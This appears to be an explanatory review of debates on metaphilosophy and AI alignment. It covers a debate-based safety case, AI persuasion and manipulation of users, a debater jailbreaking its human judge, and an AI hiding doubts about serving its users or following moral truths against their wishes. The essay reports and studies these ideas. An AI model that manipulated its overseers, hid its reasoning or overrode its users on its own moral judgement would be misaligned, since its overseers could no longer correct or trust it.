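Shah thought it could. In a discussion in late 2018, he said that if the people running AIs agree that metaphilosophy needs solving, a well-motivated AI will help them, for instance by bringing up arguments they hadn't considered. If they don't agree, he was very pessimistic that any AI would solve it against their wishes. He therefore saw this mostly as a problem of social coordination. Dai asked why the same reasoning wouldn't make alignment less urgent, since people could coordinate to delay AI until they had solved it. Shah answered that it is easier to agree on rules for a technology that doesn't exist yet than to stop one already being developed. Dai doubted this, because AI development was once in the future too, and nobody had agreed to stop it then.

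Dai and Shah discussed the technical side in February 2019, under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. Dai argued that corrigible AIs would need some protection against corrupting their users' values, whether by accident or because someone wanted them to. A corrigible AI that is unsure what to do asks a person, but in a fast-moving world the questions might corrupt that person. Shah suggested that the person and the AI could first develop a theory of value corruption together, and put off any dangerous questions until they had it. He also argued more generally that if people could make progress on metaphilosophy now, it should only be easier with a corrigible AI to help.

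Dai replied that "solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem", so if people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, the AI probably won't help much, especially compared with how much it speeds up technology. He also wanted an early start on a backup plan, an AI whose ultimate goal is whatever a group of idealised humans would conclude after long reflection. It would treat what it learns from real people only as evidence of that conclusion. Such an AI might recover after its users became corrupted, but any corruption from before the switch to this design would probably be permanent.

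Shah found this unconvincing. If Dai meant that metaphilosophy is too hard for AI, that would be true however much people worked on it beforehand, so it gave them no reason to start early. If he meant that AI couldn't help because people hadn't already tried, Shah saw no argument for it. An AI that is bad at philosophy will be bad at metaphilosophy, since metaphilosophy is a philosophical problem, but Dai also needs a reason to expect the AI to be bad at philosophy, which his reply leaves out. His reason is that machine learning can't easily capture how people do philosophy. Shah expected AI, like people, to be better at technology than at philosophy, but he did not conclude that it would be no help.

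### A safety case based on debate

In May 2025, Dai raised the same worry with researchers working on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe to use in a particular setting. In this setting, an AI company uses the system internally on research questions that would take a person 5 to 15 days, excluding questions that involve value judgements. One of its assumptions is "good human input", meaning that people, or a model that simulates them, must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they have to judge.

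The sketch also relies on low stakes. If one bad decision can do at most ρ of damage, and the developers retrain the system after k decisions, then bad decisions can do at most ρk of damage before the developers can correct it. Given a perfect training objective, the total shortfall over T decisions grows no faster than ρk√T. A hundred times as many decisions makes this bound ten times as large, so the bound on the average shortfall per decision keeps falling.

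Philosophical errors can invalidate this calculation. A bad binding deal makes ρ enormous. And if the judges are mistaken about a philosophical question, the training objective is not perfect, so retraining will teach the system the same mistake. Buhl and colleagues avoid much of this problem by excluding value judgements, but this also excludes many of the questions Dai cares about most.

Dai asked what would happen when debate gave its judges, simulated or real, inputs unlike those they were used to. A judge might give a confused answer to a kind of question she had never considered, or need a very long time to think. A debater might even find a strange input that affected her as a jailbreak affects a language model. Geoffrey Irving, the lead author of the 2018 debate paper and a co-author of the safety case, broadly agreed. His team was looking for versions of debate that report uncertainty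 when the judge's questions differ too much from familiar ones. He said the method wouldn't be competitive if too many important questions were like that.

Irving also hoped to replace some human judgements with formal theories, even imperfect ones. Newtonian physics, for example, is wrong but has lasted because it works over a wide range of conditions. People using debate might never reach the better theory their AIs had found, but they could still learn that a question fell outside the conditions where the old one works, and decline to rely on the answer.

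Dai answered that people can see that their philosophical theories fail on some questions but can't say exactly where they hold. The physics example tends to support him. Newton's formula for kinetic energy is about 0.75% too low at a tenth of the speed of light and about 19% too low at half the speed of light, so an engineer who knows the speed can tell how far to trust the formula. We have no similar way to measure how far a question about digital minds is from everyday morality. Dai also worried that people who accept a wrong philosophical idea are hard to talk out of it. He hoped that humanity could still make progress if left to itself, but thought the process too fragile to withstand much outside pressure.

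Another commenter thought that this had little to do with debate. Some questions have true answers that take a lot of computation to find, and they cause trouble in technical subjects as well as in philosophy. Questions in ethics and decision theory, on this view, have no true answers, and people have to decide what they want by weighing their intuitions. Choosing a bad way to do so could squander most of the future's value, but that would be a separate problem from making debate work. Christiano drew roughly the same distinction in 2018, but it depends on a disputed claim about ethics, because if moral questions do have true answers, a debate judge can get them wrong.

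Experiments can't easily test this part of the dispute, because researchers need questions with known answers to score the judges. Irving's case for optimism also depends on what competition between AIs demands, not only on the method. If an AI's users could survive that competition only with a perfect theory, knowing the limits of an imperfect one would not save them. Irving thought people had "a shot" at avoiding that situation, but he was not confident. He put the probability that Dai's concerns would cause real trouble lower than Dai did, "but not that low".

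## Can AIs learn to do philosophy well without a theory of it?

AI models have already learned some philosophy from human writing without anyone giving them a theory of it. It is much less clear whether they will become good enough at it before people rely on them for irreversible decisions. Between 2023 and 2026, Dai argued that they probably won't without a deliberate human effort, and he became more doubtful that people are fit to make it.

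### Why do so few people work on the problem?

Dai's September 2023 post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* describes how he came to the subject. He got interested in science at ten, then wondered what justified the scientific method. That took him to probability theory, then decision theory and, at about 35, metaphilosophy. Each step seemed obvious to him, but he guessed that it left behind 90–99% of the people who had come that far. At that rate, four steps would leave between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million.

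He also described the views of four people he knew, which did not reassure him. One expected the first advanced AI to upload human minds quickly and defer to them on philosophy. Another was confident in an idea for making AI philosophically competent but was too busy to write it up. A third kept metaphilosophy in mind while working on other things, and the fourth thought it important but felt better suited to working on intent alignment.

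A commenter who shared Dai's interest thought the concept was "so hopelessly broad" that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem reaches it by definition. The commenter also believed that people reason badly in long abstract chains without regular feedback from the real world, and expected to learn more philosophy by building a company than by thinking in isolation. Dai asked which philosophical questions building a company would clarify. The commenter said that acting in the world had made their own values and decisions much clearer, though this is not the same as settling a question in ethics.

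The same commenter suspected there may be no right way to do philosophy. Dai had considered this possibility too and wished more people would study it. Another participant argued that the lack of a right way would make the work more urgent, because people would then have to decide which methods they endorse before handing questions to something smarter than themselves.

Dai has since divided metaphilosophy into smaller tasks, such as identifying what philosophical problems have in common or formalising one part of philosophy. He has also described a case in which an otherwise aligned superintelligence must quickly decide which alliances to join, how to respond to threats and whether to modify itself. Its user isn't a philosopher, and it can't accurately predict what the user would conclude after years of thought. Together, these largely answer the complaint about breadth. Most of the later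 dispute is about a harder problem, the lack of correction from reality.

### Hands, and competence by default

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (January 2024), Dai compared philosophy to drawing hands, which image generators got wrong, for example by giving a person six fingers, even when they could produce a convincing landscape. He argued that philosophy has many of the features that made hands difficult but lacks the ones that made the difficulty temporary.

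| | Hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data is scarce | Yes | Yes |
| Much of the available data is unhelpful | Yes | Yes |
| The subject is a small share of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| People can quickly produce more good data | Yes | No |
| People understand the principles explicitly | Yes | No |
| People can easily recognise a good result | Yes | No |

Dai later noted that image models had become much better at drawing hands, although leading models of the time still couldn't count the eight fingers in a picture (three counted ten and one counted twelve). The improvement in drawing confirms only the easy half of his prediction.

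A commenter asked why AIs wouldn't become competent at philosophy by default, by learning from the existing literature and from human evaluation, including debate and amplification. The commenter argued that people would notice if an AI were bad at philosophy and wouldn't give it power, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The commenter also asked why philosophy should be singled out, since if people can't tell good philosophy from philosophy that merely looks good, they have the same trouble with economic policies.

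Dai replied that people can probably recover from a bad economic policy, but might not recover if many of them used new technology to lock in their present values to show loyalty to a religion or ideology. He also worried about AIs optimised for persuasion, since people wouldn't know how to resist bad but persuasive arguments. He was uncertain about many of the commenter's other questions, and he thought the uncertainty itself left a lot of room for risk.

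The comparison with mathematics supports Dai's position more than the commenter's. People would notice a bad AI mathematician because they can check its proofs. An AI that gave fluent but mistaken answers about ethics would be much harder to spot, especially for the people it had convinced.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog defended default competence at greater length in a 2026 guest essay for Forethought. Evolution did not select for true philosophical beliefs, but it gave people a general ability to reason, and some philosophical knowledge came with it. Superintelligence might bring philosophical skill in the same way. Bentham's Bulldog was unsure that it would, because reflection might make a system's beliefs consistent with each other without correcting its starting points. He estimated about a 60% chance that AIs could, even in principle, settle the major moral questions correctly.

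It also describes two ways to improve the odds. In the first, philosophers grade AIs for skill, whether or not they agree with the conclusions, and the improved AIs then grade the next generation. This works only if each grader can recognise philosophy that is better than its own. If each round has a 90% chance of passing on sound standards, the chance that ten rounds in a row will do so is only about 35%. Recognising a good answer also isn't always easier than finding one. On a chessboard of arbitrary size, for example, checking that a move is best is about as hard as finding the best move.

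The second plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligences with different rules for forming beliefs, see which does best on questions with checkable answers, and then trust it on questions whose answers can't be checked. That could eliminate sloppy reasoners. But two systems might do equally well in physics and forecasting and still give different weight to the intuition that torture is worse than any number of dust specks, and no result in physics would show which weighting is right. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that getting morality right may require the right starting intuitions.

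### Does philosophy use the same methods as science?

Timothy Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, holds that philosophy is a science that differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. An April 2026 post, *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, considers what this would mean for AI. If philosophy's methods overlap heavily with those of the other sciences, an AI that can do science can do philosophy too. And if philosophy advances through thousands of small contributions rather than rare visionaries, many copies of an AI can work on it at once. The writer had leaned towards Williamson about six months earlier, but by the time of the post thought Dai was more likely to be right.

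Dai asks why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand its nature so much less well. Mathematics has formal logic and set theory. Science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. Dai grants that these formalisms are far from perfect, but says philosophy has nothing remotely like them.

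His argument is stronger for mathematics than for science. Formal logic is useful in practice because it lets a computer check a proof line by line. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable, and developers didn't need it to build AIs that help scientists. Experiments correct scientists, whether human or artificial. One commenter observed that an AI that decided 2+2=5 wouldn't get far, while only people could stop one that adopted a terrible moral code, and only while they had the power to. This difference in feedback matters for automation whether or not philosophy counts as a science.

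Another participant was more optimistic because they thought philosophy's proper job may be to clarify language, as Ludwig Wittgenstein believed. Language models are already good at this, and companies have strong reasons to make them better. But clarifying language wouldn't be enough for an AI to decide whether it should give in to a threat.

### Is the difficulty one of ability or of disposition?

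In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argued that making AIs disposed to do "human-like" philosophy is harder than making them able to do it. By "human-like" he means the kind that people would endorse on reflection. He avoids the word "correct" because ethics, at least, may have no correct method that every rational being would converge on. He expects the ability to arrive eventually by default, because a superintelligence would know better than we do how people would extend their concepts to strange new cases.

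Carlsmith also thinks that a lot of philosophy can wait. People get philosophical questions wrong all the time without disastrous results, and an AI doesn't need sophisticated ethics to classify killing everyone as undesirable. He thinks people need to take the next few steps well, but don't need to know in advance how they will solve every philosophical problem that matters to the future.

His main exception is manipulation. An AI that can predict and control people's reactions has to judge which ways of talking to them are acceptable, and often it can't ask them. The case may be too complicated to explain, or there may be no time. Or the AI may know that a person will say yes to one wording of the question and no to another, so asking could itself be manipulation. Postponing the problem is also risky, because people would be relying on such AIs while researching it.

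Dai replied that the essay underrated the difficulties. Human examples and evaluations are slow and expensive to collect, nobody can fully trust them as a standard, and the evaluations become unsafe once a superhuman system optimises against them. Methods for supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors had so far seemed underwhelming, and an AI might look philosophically competent while lacking important parts of what people do. Philosophers also disagree so much that many of their conclusions and methods must be wrong. Developers would have to impose one tradition on everyone, reproduce the whole range of traditions, or find a compromise, and Dai thought none of these acceptable.

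Carlsmith anticipated the last point. He compares "whose version of philosophy?" to the familiar question of whom an AI should be aligned with, and deliberately leaves both open. That is reasonable in an essay about technique, but somebody has to answer before training starts. His point about ability also depends on timing. If AIs surpass people at most things several years before they become good at philosophy, their philosophical competence may come too late, and Carlsmith agrees that having it early might matter.

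### Could alignment training make an AI worse at philosophy?

Dai has also suggested that training an AI to be loyal could damage its reasoning. Nobody has settled what moral claims mean or whether any are objectively true, so a good reasoner should be uncertain about the nature of values. If objective moral truths exist, an AI might be obliged to follow them even against its users' wishes. An AI that takes this possibility seriously can't be completely sure that it should serve its users, and training for complete loyalty would penalise that doubt. The training might lead the AI to become convinced that there are no moral truths, to profess uncertainty without ever applying it to its own values, or to hide its doubts.

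If this is right, the same human feedback that was supposed to produce philosophical competence by default could suppress it. The idea was new to Dai and he was unsure how much weight to give it, but it made him less hopeful about AIs that are both aligned and philosophically competent. Such AIs had been his main hope for the future, apart from a lasting pause in AI development.

The argument assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can affect what it does. A commenter suggested separating beliefs from actions by having one system do philosophical research with no view of itself as an agent, another plan on people's behalf, and a third just follow instructions. Developers may also not need an AI to be completely certain, since a civil servant can reliably carry out a policy while doubting that it is right. Dai's worry applies mainly to training that punishes an AI for doubting as well as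 for disobeying.

### Are people good enough to oversee it?

Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (November 2025) lists the AI risks he had tried to make "legible", or clear enough for company leaders, officials and voters to take seriously. He was more concerned with stopping people from deploying advanced AI while unaware of these problems than with speeding up research. Pausing AI was now his plan A, and improving its philosophical competence was part of plan B. One danger of plan B is that making an AI seem philosophically competent is much easier than making it competent. He also remained unconvinced by Christiano's attempts to repair amplification.

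In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai wrote that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take at least several decades, judging by fields such as the philosophy of mathematics. In June 2026 he and Forethought's Fin Moorhouse discussed whether the wisdom of leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

A month later, in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he wrote that humans "can't safely serve as builders, overseers, or alignment targets for powerful AIs". He listed eight kinds of flaw, including that people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, don't realise it, and are easy to manipulate with plausible arguments, and that much of their morality is a competition for status. He argued that more time to think wouldn't be enough, because people must also correct these flaws, and that process might fail. His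 hope rests on humanity's somewhat mysterious progress on them over a very long time.

If Dai is right about overseers, amplification and debate are less promising, since both depend on human judgement, and so is any plan in which philosophers grade AIs. But his reason for hope counts slightly against his pessimism, because whatever let flawed people correct each other in the past might also help them correct an AI, provided its mistakes are slow and reversible.

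Toby Ord, the philosopher whose book *The Precipice* proposed the long reflection, replied that he agreed with so much of this that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. But Ord would secure humanity against the most urgent risks before thinking things through, while Dai doubted that anyone could make humanity secure until it had corrected most of its flaws. Ord also said he wasn't sure how to give a clear meaning to the claim that "humans are bad at philosophy".

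Dai hasn't answered that doubt in the discussion, but his reply to Carlsmith suggests one answer. If philosophers divide equally among three incompatible theories, at least two-thirds are wrong, whichever theory is true. If most are also confident, they are badly calibrated. This gives the statement a meaning even if no one knows the right answers. This argument doesn't show that any other thinker would do better, and it applies only to questions that have a right answer.

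### Has AI's philosophy fallen behind its mathematics?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

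Nobody can certify an AI's philosophical argument in this way. This is only weak evidence of the lag Dai predicted, because nobody can certify a human philosopher's argument overnight either. If an AI had worked out last year whether insects deserve moral concern, people would still be arguing about its answer.

Readers of a computer-checked proof don't need to trust its author, but philosophy has no such checker, so its readers rely partly on knowing who wrote an argument. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) defends this practice, arguing that a respected colleague's careful choice of words is stronger evidence that an article deserves attention than their passive approval of a model's output.

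No one has published a measurement of how good current models are at original philosophy, or of whether their progress in it is falling behind their progress in mathematics. The nearest thing is the *AI Philosophy Competition*, which closed to entries on 31 October 2026 and will announce results at the end of January. Entrants could submit up to three original essays, written mainly by AI with some human guidance, and had to explain how they produced each one. The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and the prizes total $11,000. The results should show how good the best AI-written essays are, but not how well a model does without a skilled person choosing the question and discarding the failures.

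Other tests measure something narrower:

- Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, followed 16 philosophy scholars and students from 2023 to 2025 and had them rate anonymised answers by people and an AI. They thought the AI good at formal logic and at reproducing knowledge, but weak in originality and in dialectical reasoning, where a thinker works through opposing positions. The sample is small and the AI is now old.
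- *From Text to Discovery* (2026) reviews earlier work in which experts distinguished AI-written philosophy from human work, including Daniel Dennett's, at a rate above chance but less reliably than expected. That measures imitation, and a good imitation of Dennett can contain a bad argument.
- *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) introduces a benchmark built on 220 US legal opinions. Three law-trained annotators answered 14 questions about the legal philosophy in each opinion, which gives 9,240 labels. A model that matched them would have shown that it can recognise and apply known positions, but not that it can improve on them.

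The remaining evidence is informal. Bentham's Bulldog considers current models better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students. Wiblin and the philosopher Will MacAskill discussed on a podcast "how absurdly useful ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy", though a useful assistant can still depend on a philosopher to notice its mistakes.

Some of this bears on the parts of philosophy that Dai thought machine learning would struggle to capture: proposing ideas (A) and changing how one thinks in response to past arguments (C). Models can plainly propose some ideas. In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), one referee reported often finding an interesting idea that deserved a good paper by someone else in papers that seemed to be AI-written. The referee also estimated that about half of these papers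 argued that AI can't be a knower or give testimony. That narrow range suggests models are weak at A, though the people who prompted and submitted the papers are partly responsible for it. The Riemann proof is better evidence that an AI can find new ideas, but in mathematics a checker can reject the bad ones.

There is less evidence for C. A model can revise its position during a conversation and apply an objection to the next case. But its parameters usually stay fixed between training runs, so the change lasts only while the argument, or a note about it, stays in its context. Retraining can make a change permanent, but then the developers decide which changes to keep. Carlsmith proposes giving AIs the chance to reflect on their ethical frameworks, and perhaps to modify themselves, in a contained setting where researchers can study the results. That would test C more directly than the studies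 above, which all evaluate finished answers.
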